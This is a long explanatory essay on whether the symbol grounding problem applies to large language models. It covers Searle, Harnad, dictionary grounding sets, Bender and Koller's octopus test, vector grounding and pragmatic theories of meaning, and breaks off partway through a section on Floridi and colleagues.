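# Whether the symbol grounding problem applies to large language models

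## What is the symbol grounding problem?

The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how the symbols inside a machine could have a meaning that does not depend on the people who read them. When a weather program prints "rain tomorrow", its users connect the word "rain" with water and take an umbrella. The program only displays certain characters when a calculation gives certain numbers. The best-known statement of the problem is *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. At the time, many researchers held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by rule. Anyone who holds this theory has to explain why human thoughts are about rain and horses at all, given that a computer's symbols seem to be about nothing until a person interprets them.

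Researchers now raise the same problem for large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts text as ungrounded, like the logical formulas of older programs. But the original argument was about one kind of machine, and how far it applies to others depends on what that kind of machine is like.

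### Symbol systems

A symbol system, as Harnad defines it, is built from physical tokens, such as scratches on paper, holes in a tape, or events in a digital computer. The tokens' shapes are arbitrary, just as the letters of "horse" look nothing like a horse. Explicit rules, themselves made of tokens, determine how tokens combine into strings and how strings turn into other strings, based only on the tokens' shapes. A reader can also interpret the whole system systematically, with single tokens standing for things and strings describing states of affairs.

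Under this definition, a symbol system must have all of these properties. A thermostat behaves in accordance with the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it contains no statement of that rule made of parts that could be recombined into other rules, so it is not a symbol system.

SHRDLU is one. Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, describes this program, which held typed conversations in English about a simulated table with coloured blocks and pyramids on it. When a user typed "pick up a big red block", the program first moved away a green block that was in the way, then lifted the red one and printed "OK". It could also answer questions about what it had done and why. Inside, its knowledge of the scene took the form of entries like these:

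```
(IS B1 BLOCK)
(COLOR-OF B1 RED)
(IS B2 PYRAMID)
(SUPPORT B1 B2)
```

SHRDLU stores other knowledge as procedures. To clear the top of an object X, the program checks whether its list has an entry recording that X supports some object Y. If so, it runs the procedure for getting rid of Y and checks again. If not, it adds an entry recording that X has a clear top. It handles word meanings in much the same way. When a user asks whether the table can pick up blocks, the program compares two labels. The dictionary entry for "pick up" requires a subject marked ANIMATE, and "table" is marked INANIMATE, so SHRDLU correctly prints "NO".

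The labels look like English words only to help human readers. Winograd mentions that the published listings replace some of the program's original symbols with more readable names. If a programmer replaced RED with Q17 everywhere it occurs, in the stored facts, the procedures and the dictionary entry for the English word "red", SHRDLU would behave exactly as before.

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1975) proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They traced the idea to formal logic, which had made progress by treating proof as a game with meaningless tokens. They also explained how symbols connect with things. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. By that standard, B1 designates a block in SHRDLU's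 simulated world, since the program can move it. But the standard is weak. The relation holds between two pieces of data because Winograd wrote the program that way, and a reader who took the blocks for crates on a dock would find the program's entries just as correct.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued that such programs don't understand anything. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) attacks "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. Its main example is a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answers questions about stories. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a program with stored information about how restaurant visits usually go can print the answer a person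 would give. Searle says the same argument applies to SHRDLU.

The argument is a thought experiment in which Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room and receives three batches of Chinese writing. He also receives rules in English for matching the symbols of one batch with those of another and for choosing which symbols to return. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the rules "a program" and the symbols he returns "answers". In time, these answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people also pass in stories and questions in English, which Searle answers in the ordinary way. The two sets of answers look equally good to the people outside, but Searle understands the English and has no idea what any of the Chinese means.

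In the Chinese case, Searle does everything the computer does. If the person in the room can follow the program without understanding Chinese, then following the program is not enough for understanding, and the computer has nothing beyond the program. Its symbols have a syntax (rules of arrangement) but no semantics (they are not about anything). Critics have replied in several ways, most famously that the whole room understands even if the person in it does not, but those replies depend on what understanding is.

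### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad borrowed Searle's example and added another. Suppose someone has to learn Chinese as a second language using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up a string of characters, finds more characters, looks those up, and so on without end. Harnad illustrates this with an entry for "zebra" that amounts to "horse" with "stripes". The entry helps only readers who already know at least one of those words, because otherwise both are just more shapes.

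Harnad thinks this version is difficult but perhaps not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages with little more. They could do it because they already had a first language and knowledge of the world, as well as word-frequency statistics and reasonable guesses about what an ancient culture would have written down. Harnad then supposes that the learner must acquire Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone. He holds that this is impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind is in the same position. A footnote adds that the task would be just as impossible with the entire body of Chinese literature. This may be the most important sentence in the paper for language models, since their training text is roughly such a body of literature.

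The two thought experiments ask different questions, although the *Primer on Computational Semantics* merges them by putting a Chinese-Chinese dictionary inside Searle's room. Searle assumes that the machine performs perfectly and asks whether it understands. Harnad starts with a learner who can't yet use the language and asks where the meaning of the first word could come from.

Harnad does not number the steps of the argument, but they go roughly like this:

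1. A symbol system handles its symbols purely by their shapes, and the shapes are arbitrary: they carry no trace of what the symbols stand for.
2. Whatever the system can look up or derive about a symbol consists of more symbols of the same sort.
3. Nobody who starts without a single meaningful symbol can arrive at meaning by going from symbol to symbol.
4. So a pure symbol system has no meaning of its own. Any meaning its symbols have comes from the people who interpret them.
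5. The symbols in human thought do have meaning without an outside interpreter.
6. So human thought is not just symbol manipulation, and a system whose symbols have meaning of their own must connect at least some of them to something other than symbols.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is supported mainly by the dictionary story. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call this story an "intuition pump", a case that prompts a judgement without proving it. Someone could reply that a rich enough set of relations between symbols does narrow down what they stand for, so a vast literature might succeed where a single dictionary fails. In his footnote, Harnad asserts the opposite but gives no separate argument for it. The first step can also be questioned. It describes machines like SHRDLU very well, but the argument as it stands would not cover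 a machine whose internal states do not have arbitrary shapes.

In Harnad's terms, symbol systems lack "intrinsic" meaning, and their meaning is instead "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. The words in a book are the standard example of parasitic meaning, because without any readers, past or future, they would be only ink. A thought about a horse does not need a reader in that way. Intrinsic meaning cannot depend on someone else's interpretation, but it can depend on the world outside the system, despite what the term suggests. Harnad's own solution gives symbols intrinsic meaning by connecting some of them to things through the senses.

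### Where Harnad and Searle part ways

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the symbol grounding problem from the Chinese room argument, though many readers treat the two as one because Harnad presents the Chinese room as an instance of the problem. The Chinese room is about understanding, which Searle leaves largely unexplained, while the grounding problem is about whether symbols mean anything, whatever understanding involves. Searle's argument also applies to every kind of program, including one that simulates the firing of each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, whereas Harnad's applies only to symbolic AI. In his 1990 paper, Harnad writes that neural networks, which learn patterns from data and do not follow explicit rules, avoid the problem as long as they are not meant to be symbol systems, and he lists this as one of their strengths.

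Searle and Harnad also disagree about the prospects for a solution. Searle allows that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but insists that no program could be enough by itself. Harnad thinks the problem can be solved and sketches a hybrid system in which a neural network links some of the symbols to sensory input. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) describes the move from Searle to Harnad as a shift from a verdict to the task of working out how a system can acquire meaning for its symbols, given that the part that manipulates them works by syntax alone.

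Harnad notes that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. Later discussion tends to omit this limit. If ungrounded symbols do everything an engineer wants from a machine, the engineer has no reason to require that they have intrinsic meaning. A language model's usefulness therefore does not settle whether its words are grounded, and finding that they are ungrounded would not make the model less useful.

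### Reference, relations between words, and understanding

The question "Do a language model's words mean anything?" can be read in at least three ways, and people who disagree about language models are often answering different versions of it.

The symbol grounding problem concerns **reference**, the relation between a word or an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. For example, "horse" refers to horses. It also concerns **inferential role**, the part of a word's meaning that lies in its relations to other words. For example, a horse is an animal, a zebra is like a horse with stripes, and a horse is not a number. Finally, it concerns **understanding**, which Searle has of the English stories but not of the Chinese ones.

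These can occur separately. After years with the dictionary, Harnad's learner might know that the character for "zebra" goes with those for "horse" and "stripes", and so have a fair grasp of inferential role, without knowing that any of this concerns animals. When a toddler points at the moon and says "moon", the word refers to the moon, though the child could say almost nothing about what follows from something being the moon. A road sign with a town's name on it refers to that town without understanding anything, though its reference is borrowed.

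Searle moves rather freely between reference and understanding. He starts from the fact that the person in the room does not understand Chinese and concludes that the symbols "don't symbolize anything", which does not obviously follow. A word on a slip of paper from the room might refer to hamburgers even though nobody inside knows it. The grounding problem is whether that reference must always come from the people outside. Harnad, starting from grounding, leaves a similar gap. He concedes that passing every test for grounded symbols would not guarantee that a system had captured "subjective meaning". Coelho Mollo and Millière make the distinction most explicitly. They argue that a language model's internal states can be about the world, but they decline to claim that the model understands language or knows what it means.

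### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Software first splits the input text into *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. Each token has an identification number that is as arbitrary as the name B1 in SHRDLU.

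The network then replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that act like coordinates in a space with very many dimensions. Layer by layer, it adjusts these lists to reflect the surrounding text, so that "bank" after "river" ends up with different numbers from "bank" after "savings". Finally, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), the text is "Thanks for all the", and the network gives a probability to "fish" and to every other word it has. To write a text, the program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

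All the numbers come from training. The network starts with random parameters and predicts the next token at each point in a huge collection of text. An algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next, then shifts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has more than 100 billion parameters and learned from hundreds of billions of words. Nobody writes a rule for clearing the top of a block or marks tables as inanimate. Instead, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explain, tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with embeddings that lie close together. This differs from SHRDLU, where the shape of a symbol has nothing to do with how people use the word.

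This first stage, *pretraining*, produces a system that continues text, so it may well follow a question with another question, as a web page might. Developers therefore add *fine-tuning*, further training that adapts the model, for example to give helpful and accurate answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements come increasingly from this later training.

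Many current models also train on images. In one method, a network learns to tell matching pairs of pictures and captions from mismatched ones. As a result, it places a photograph of a horse near the words "a brown horse" in a shared embedding space. Such a model has more information than Harnad's learner with the dictionary, but it receives the photograph, like the words, as a list of numbers.

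## How did Harnad think words are tied to the world?

Harnad's answer starts with two human abilities, which he calls discrimination and identification. Discrimination is telling two things apart and judging how alike they are, as when someone compares two horses. People can do this without knowing what either animal is. Identification is assigning a thing to a category, as when someone calls an animal a horse rather than a mule or a donkey. His 1990 paper proposes a different internal state for each ability, neither of which is a symbol.

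### Icons, features and names

Discrimination depends on *iconic representations*, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. To compare two horses, the system lays one copy over the other and registers how much they differ.

Icons are no use for identification because there are too many of them. A single horse casts a different image from every angle, and the images of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. The system therefore needs *categorical representations*, which are icons filtered down to the features that reliably separate the members of a category from anything the learner might confuse with them. A few of these filters may be innate, but evolution could hardly have supplied one for every category people need, so people have to learn most of them.

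Harnad suggests that a neural network could do the learning. It would receive icons, try to name them, get feedback about the right name, and adjust its connections until it named them reliably. The name "horse" can be as arbitrary as any label in SHRDLU, but the network produces it because of something in the sensory input from a horse.

One old objection is that no such features exist. Wittgenstein's discussion of games persuaded many philosophers that the members of a category often share only a family resemblance. Harnad replies that people do sort horses successfully, so something in the input must let them do it, and that more abstract categories may rest on words instead. This shows that the input contains enough information, but not that all horses share some feature, since a network could rely on a weighted mixture of many features, none of them present in every horse.

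Names attached to categories in this way still don't mean anything, according to Harnad. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a set of names that merely go with the right objects is "just an inert taxonomy". Producing "horse" whenever a horse appears is not yet stating that this is a horse, because the response has no parts that could combine with others. Meaning requires names that combine into descriptions, as in his main example:

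"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Suppose a child has learned to identify horses and stripes but has never seen a zebra. If told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, the child could in principle recognise one on first meeting it. "Zebra" inherits its connection to the world from the two words that define it. The same definition was useless to the learner who had only the Chinese dictionary. Harnad thinks descriptions like this, with the help of a few logical words such as "not" and "all", can supply the rest of a language. He insists that there must be some starting words, but not that "horse" has to be one of them.

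Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, calls the two routes direct and indirect grounding, and illustrates them with a castaway on an island where the only food is mushrooms. Some are toxic, but not obviously so. A castaway alone has to learn the difference by eating mushrooms and suffering the consequences, which is direct grounding. A companion who knows the difference could describe it instead, which is indirect grounding, but this works only if the castaway already knows what the words in the description refer to.

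### How many words need direct grounding?

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, tried to count them using ordinary English dictionaries. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), they treat a dictionary as a directed graph, in which each point is a word and an arrow runs from every word used in a definition to the word it defines. They leave out words such as "if" and "of", which have a grammatical job but no referent.

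A learner who knows some set of words can work out a new one if its definition uses only words that are in the set or that the learner can work out from it. If the learner can reach the whole dictionary this way, the starting set is a *grounding set*. The smallest possible one is a minimal grounding set, or MinSet. Here is an invented dictionary of eight words:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| zebra | a horse with stripes |
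| horse | an animal with hooves |
| hoof | a foot, on some animals |
| animal | something with legs |
| leg | what is between an animal and its foot |
| foot | what is under a leg |
| stripe | one of several lines |
| line | one stripe |

Someone who knows only "horse" and "stripe" can work out "zebra" and "line" but no other words. "Hoof" requires "foot" and "animal", both of those require "leg", and "leg" requires both of them. Someone who starts with "leg" and "stripe" can work out all the other words. "Leg" gives "animal" and "foot", which together give "hoof". "Animal" and "hoof" give "horse", "horse" and "stripe" give "zebra", and "stripe" also gives "line". No single word would be enough, so "leg" and "stripe" are a MinSet, as are "leg" and "line".

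Some definitions in the toy dictionary are circular. "Leg" forms a circle with "animal" and another with "foot", and "stripe" forms one with "line". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) proves that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it includes at least one word from every circle. If a learner knows no word in a circle, definitions can't teach any of them, because each definition uses another unknown word from the circle. If the learner knows at least one word in every circle, there is always an unknown word whose definition uses only known words, so the learner can work through the dictionary until every word is known.

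Real dictionaries are too complex for anyone to find their MinSets by eye. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues first removed every word that no definition uses, then every word that no remaining definition uses, and so on. In the toy dictionary, this removes "zebra", then "horse", then "hoof". They called what was left the Kernel and searched it for MinSets.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | MinSet |
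|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The MinSets make up 1.3% to 1.5% of the words. For the two larger dictionaries, the figures are only close to the minimum, even after several days of computing, because no known method solves this kind of problem quickly in general. Cambridge and Longman, both learners' dictionaries, are supposed to define everything with 2,000 common words. Their definitions use other words too, though far fewer than 2,000 would have been enough.

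Each dictionary has a huge number of different MinSets, so there is no single list of basic words. Words in the Kernel tend to be more frequent than the rest, and people learn them younger, but the differences are modest.

The counts also depend on some drastic simplifications. The analysis uses only the first meaning of each word. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) explains that a program would otherwise have to work out which meaning each definition uses. The analysis also ignores word order, so it treats "a horse with stripes" the same as "stripes with a horse". Nobody learns a language by first mastering 373 words and then reading the dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues expect people to learn words from both experience and explanation throughout their lives, and claim only that the first words can't come from definitions.

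That much seems right, and it gives mathematical support to Harnad's story about the Chinese dictionary. But the proof covers only definitions, so it leaves open whether someone could learn the first words from a vast literature, even though they couldn't from a dictionary. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reject this possibility because they hold that associations between words are just as ungrounded as definitions. The proof also doesn't show that the meanings of the first words have to come through the senses.

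### Learning to see a category

If direct grounding works by filtering out irrelevant features, then learning a category should change how its members look. Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates*, using new black-and-white textures of two invented kinds, "Kalamites" and "Lakamites". The kinds differed in the tiny patterns they contained, which the researchers scattered across the whole image so that participants couldn't identify the kind from any single spot. Participants saw 400 images, pressed K or L for each, and got immediate feedback on whether they were right.

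In the first experiment, 28 of 42 people reached 80% accuracy and stayed there. In the second, 41 new participants also rated how different the textures in a pair looked, on a scale from 1 to 9, before and after training. The main comparison is between 18 people who learned the categories during training and 15 who never did. After training, the learners rated pairs from different categories as 1.8 points more different than before. The others' ratings rose by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Learners also rated textures from the same category as slightly more alike, but this effect was significant only in the easier version of the task.

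Both groups saw the same number of images, so exposure alone doesn't explain the result. But people might rate two things as more different just because they have different names for them, so the researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In the learners, an early response, about a fifth of a second after an image appeared, became weaker. Researchers usually connect this response with perception, not with decisions. One weakness is that the researchers didn't assign people to be learners. Those who went on to succeed already saw a bigger difference between the two kinds before training.

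The experiment fits Harnad's idea of a learned filter, but it doesn't show that such a filter gives a name its meaning. In *Language writ large*, Harnad points out that artificial neural networks show the same effect, even though they don't perceive anything. As they learn a difficult category, their internal states for its members move closer together and further from their states for everything else.

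### Harnad's verdict on language models

Harnad distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person. T2 covers only what a machine can do with words. T3 adds everything a person can do with the things the words refer to, so only a robot could pass it. For example, a T3 system could go out and pick edible mushrooms as well as discuss them.

*Language writ large*, written as a conversation with GPT-4, places language models firmly on the T2 side. Harnad argues that a learner can ground new words indirectly, through descriptions, only if it already has some grounded words. A language model starts with none, so he concludes that the descriptions in its training text cannot ground its words even partly. He compares the model to a dictionary, whose words depend on the experience of the people who wrote it.

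Users can still learn meanings from a model. When a chatbot describes a zebra as a horse with stripes, a reader who knows horses and stripes learns what "zebra" refers to. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a December 2025 blog post replying to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad says that the defining words have to be grounded for the learner but not for the source. He describes the models as "cheating" on the Turing test with a superhuman supply of crib notes.

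Harnad doesn't claim to know why the cheating works so well. One of his hunches in *Language writ large* is that, in a large enough body of text, the overall pattern of what people do and don't say resembles the world a little, even though single words don't resemble anything. This would make text slightly iconic, but it wouldn't change his verdict, because in his theory icons have no meaning by themselves.

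Harnad's 2025 post treats the capacity to act on things as critical to grounding, so adding a camera to a language model wouldn't be enough. In 1990, he had set movement aside in a footnote, assuming that it would work much like the senses. *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, his conversation with another chatbot, explains why action matters. He describes categories there as things one has to do "THIS and not THAT with", such as eating them or running away. Grounding depends on a history of doing the right or wrong thing and facing the consequences. Limited senses can be enough for this. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, grounded enough words through her remaining senses to learn the rest through language.

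*Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* also describes text-only models as completely ungrounded, but it treats understanding as a matter of degree. It says models that also take images or other inputs may have a shallow form of understanding.

T3 is also a much higher standard than Harnad's account of direct grounding seems to require. A simple robot that learned by trial and error which mushrooms to collect would have done what the castaway did for that category, while failing T3 in almost every other way. In the conversation with DeepSeek, Harnad dismisses partial systems as fragments of human ability, like chess programs. That may be a good reason not to call them models of the human mind, but it doesn't rule out that one of their words is grounded.

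### Do the senses reach the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that Harnad's solution is incomplete. Connecting the word "horse" to a visual representation of a horse connects one internal state to another. Unless a theory also explains why the visual representation is about horses, it has only moved the problem from the word to the representation.

Harnad could answer that an icon resembles its object. In a footnote to the 1990 paper, he argues that this resemblance is a physical fact, not a matter of interpretation, because one can measure how far the process that turned the object into the icon could be reversed. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the resemblance would then be the source of the icon's meaning, and that how it produces meaning would still need to be explained. Harnad's remark about the camera supports them, since he says a photograph of a horse means nothing by itself,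 even though it closely resembles the horse.

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device called a sensorigraph, implanted at birth in millions of people, that records everything they see, hear and do. Engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of these recordings, much as a language model predicts the next word. The network's representations of words would have the richest possible links to sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it would only have received data produced by other beings' dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that sensorimotor grounding, which links a word to a system's perceptions and actions, differs from referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it is about.

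The argument works against the idea that a link to sensory data is enough, but less well against Harnad's full account, which also includes a causal connection to objects and a history of correction. Harnad's castaway has both, having eaten a mushroom and become ill, which the sensorigraph network has never done. An internal state that leads the castaway to treat a toxic mushroom as edible is mistaken whether or not anyone is there to interpret it. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that most philosophical theories of representation rely on causal connections together with a history of learning or selection, partly because the history explains how a representation can be wrong.

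Harnad took a harder case for his view from the philosopher Saul Kripke. People might have learned the word "gold" from shiny yellow metal, some or even all of which was fool's gold. Harnad accepts that "gold" would still have been the right word for what they were trying to pick out. But their feature detectors would have responded the same way to gold and fool's gold, so they can't be what made the word refer to only one of them.

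If the history of correction matters more than the sense organs, Harnad also needs to explain why the correction has to come through a body, since training also corrects a language model billions of times. He discounts this training because the model's mistakes are wrong guesses about words, not about things in the world like the castaway's mushrooms.

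## Does the problem carry over from symbols to language models?

Harnad aimed his 1990 argument at symbol systems and exempted neural networks. The best-known case for applying it to language models anyway comes from two computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as

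M ⊆ E × I

E contains the expressions of a language, and I contains communicative intents, the things people want to get across. Each pair in M links an expression to an intent it can convey. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent. A body of text gives a learner expressions but no intents. For example, it may contain the words "Open the window!" but not the window or anyone's wish to have it open.

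### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A types. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

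Bender and Koller think O might fool A for a while, because much of what A and B send each other is small talk, which only has to be coherent. But then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build the device. It can only draw on B's replies to similarly worded messages, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this, but only because A is used to messages from people and reads meaning into the reply.

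Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs B for a way to make them into a weapon. Bender and Koller predict that O would fail here.

Searle assumed perfect answers, but Bender and Koller make the riskier claim that the answers themselves will eventually fall short. People always have new things to say, so O, the octopus in their thought experiment, would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They add that more text wouldn't help, however long O listened.

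Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its answers recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They then gave it "Three plus five equals" five times. It continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once without a number. They concluded that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text.

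### What is left without the prediction

The prediction has failed. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate that followed, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave some of the same prompts to GPT-3. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some rewording of the prompt, gave reasonable advice about the bear. By 2023, models often gave plausible replies about coconut catapults, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who dropped the prediction from their own version of the story. Today's chatbots handle such requests routinely, but they are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller. Their claim covers only systems that, like GPT-3, learn solely by predicting text, and chatbots also learn from human feedback and often from images.

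Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, explains O's failure by extending the story. Suppose O can also listen to C and D, two islanders who have become expert at fighting bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. O could then give A excellent advice without having encountered a stick, so it had needed more of the right text, not a different kind of input. Most people couldn't help A fight a bear either, but nobody concludes from this that they don't know what "stick" means.

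Bender and Koller's formal claim, that O would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", is weaker than their examples. No number of successes can refute it, because there might always be a harder test. *To Dissect an Octopus* defends the examples as illustrations meant to show what B has and O lacks. B has handled rope and can picture what A is facing, whereas O has only ever received signals and couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

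This is still enough to prompt the intuition that O's messages have meaning only for the castaways. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, nobody ever notices the switch, and the intuition remains. But this version lacks what distinguished the octopus test from the Chinese room, and it offers no independent evidence that O's words are meaningless.

If text is enough for O to give good advice about ropes and coconuts, it must carry a lot of information about them. Another of Bender and Koller's examples supports this. They imagine a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without ever seeing a program run, and then has to predict a program's output. They admit that this code includes unit tests, which record what result a piece of code should give for a certain input, but reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developers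 had equipped it to recognise them. But a model trained to predict the next token of a unit test will do better if it works out what the code does, even if nobody has equipped it to recognise tests. Ordinary writing is full of similar records, such as someone's account of pulling a rope and what happened next.

### From symbols to vectors

Coelho Mollo and Millière restate the grounding problem for machines that compute with *vectors*, lists of numbers such as embeddings. They think the problem arises even though vectors, unlike Harnad's symbols, aren't arbitrary. A language model's vectors stand for statistical relations between tokens, so a "carousel of numbers" merely replaces Harnad's merry-go-round of symbols. Their vector grounding problem is how these numbers, and the words the model produces from them, could be about anything in the world without a human to interpret them.

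Harnad's exemption for neural networks doesn't settle whether the problem carries over to language models, because the networks in his proposal received sensory patterns from objects, whereas a language model receives tokens. Still, the restated argument starts from a weaker premise than the original. Harnad could say that the shape of a symbol carries no trace of what it stands for, but a word's vector reflects how people use the word, which depends partly on what the world is like.

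Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "grounding" for several different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five:

| Notion | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | the word "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | a word and the system's perceptions and actions | "football" and the movement of kicking or the sound of a ball |
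| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and the words "unmarried" and "male" |
| Communicative | two speakers' interpretations of what they have said | a listener asks a speaker to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
| Epistemic | words and a store of information | MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, compares a patient's symptoms with its rules about blood infections |

They argue that only referential grounding answers the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. Speakers who agree on an interpretation must already have thoughts that are about something, and the entries in a medical database need grounding as much as the questions people ask it. Relations between words can form indefinitely many coherent networks, so something else has to explain why a given network fits our world rather than another.

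Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts this elimination but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. The elimination achieves rather little by itself, because Coelho Mollo and Millière define referential grounding as whatever makes a representation hook onto the world, which names the thing to be explained without explaining it. One of the other four kinds of grounding might still be part of the explanation. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) proposes that relational grounding is, because people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in the relations between words, and training turns those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models can solve the problem, mainly through fine-tuning on human feedback.

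### Does the problem depend on a theory of meaning?

Gubelmann argues that there is no grounding problem to solve. An engineering problem, such as a robot's failure to match the word "cup" with the cup in front of its camera, remains no matter what theorists think about it. A philosophical problem disappears once people stop thinking about the subject in a certain way. The octopus can do everything anyone asks of it if it has enough text, so Gubelmann concludes that anyone who still demands grounding must have a philosophical problem in mind. According to Gubelmann, that problem can have only two sources.

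The symbol grounding problem has two sources. One is the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is symbol manipulation, which Harnad was discussing in 1990. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's famous version, the symbols belong to an unconscious inner language, often called Mentalese. The other source is the idea that words have meaning by corresponding to things, as "stick" does to sticks. Gubelmann argues that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models, because they contain no Mentalese and correspondence is a poor theory of meaning.

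Gubelmann proposes a pragmatic theory in place of correspondence, on which words get their meaning from the norms a community follows in using them. "This is a dog" means something, unlike "tkr br drkg", because English speakers have norms for when to say it. The norms also connect claims with one another. For example, someone who says that a ball is red has to accept that it isn't white all over. People who follow these norms leave patterns in what they write, from which a language model can infer the norms.

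This explains well why nobody needs to ground English, but it is less clear that it solves the problem for a language model. The norms for "this is a dog" involve dogs, since a speaker who points at a cat and calls it a dog has made a mistake. A text preserves such occasions only where somebody wrote about them. Bender and Koller had already objected that "meaning is use" refers to what people do with language in the world, not to the distribution of words in a corpus. Gubelmann also notes, in an appendix, that following a norm takes more than behaving in accordance with it, because one has to be able to decide not to follow it. If a language model, like a thermostat, can't do that, its words have meaning only because of the norms that people follow, and Harnad would call that meaning parasitic.

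The claim about Mentalese has a different weakness. Fodor introduced this inner language to explain *productivity*, the ability to form endlessly many new sentences (for example, by adding another "daughter's" to "Sarah is Mary's daughter's daughter"), and *systematicity*, the way thoughts connect with each other, as in logical inference. In 2024, Gubelmann found no solid evidence that language models were productive in Fodor's sense, and some evidence that they were poor at systematic inference. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so this part of the case is out of date. It also fits badly with the rest of the case, because Gubelmann cites the models' success at many linguistic tasks as evidence for the pragmatic theory. As models improve, Fodor's argument gives more reason to look for something like Mentalese inside them. Gubelmann accepts that the case would need rethinking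 if researchers found decisive reasons to posit it.

But the grounding question can arise without inner symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention cells in the brain's visual area V1 that respond to edges. We can ask why the activity of these cells represents edges without supposing that it belongs to a language. A community's norms can't explain this, since no community uses those cells to say anything. Gubelmann makes the same point about Mentalese, and it also applies to a model's vectors. Gubelmann could consistently reply that the vectors don't represent anything, but that claim needs a separate argument, which the pragmatic theory of words doesn't provide.

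### Working around the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, give a third answer: the models don't solve the grounding problem but circumvent it, by using text that people have already grounded. Their analysis compares two routes from a person's situation, h, to claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable sources and interprets them. On the other route, the person types a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets that. Each route ends in a set of propositions, and each proposition is itself a set, containing all the possible worlds in which it is true. "Snow is white", for example, is the set of worlds with white snow. The model's answer is sound when

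P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

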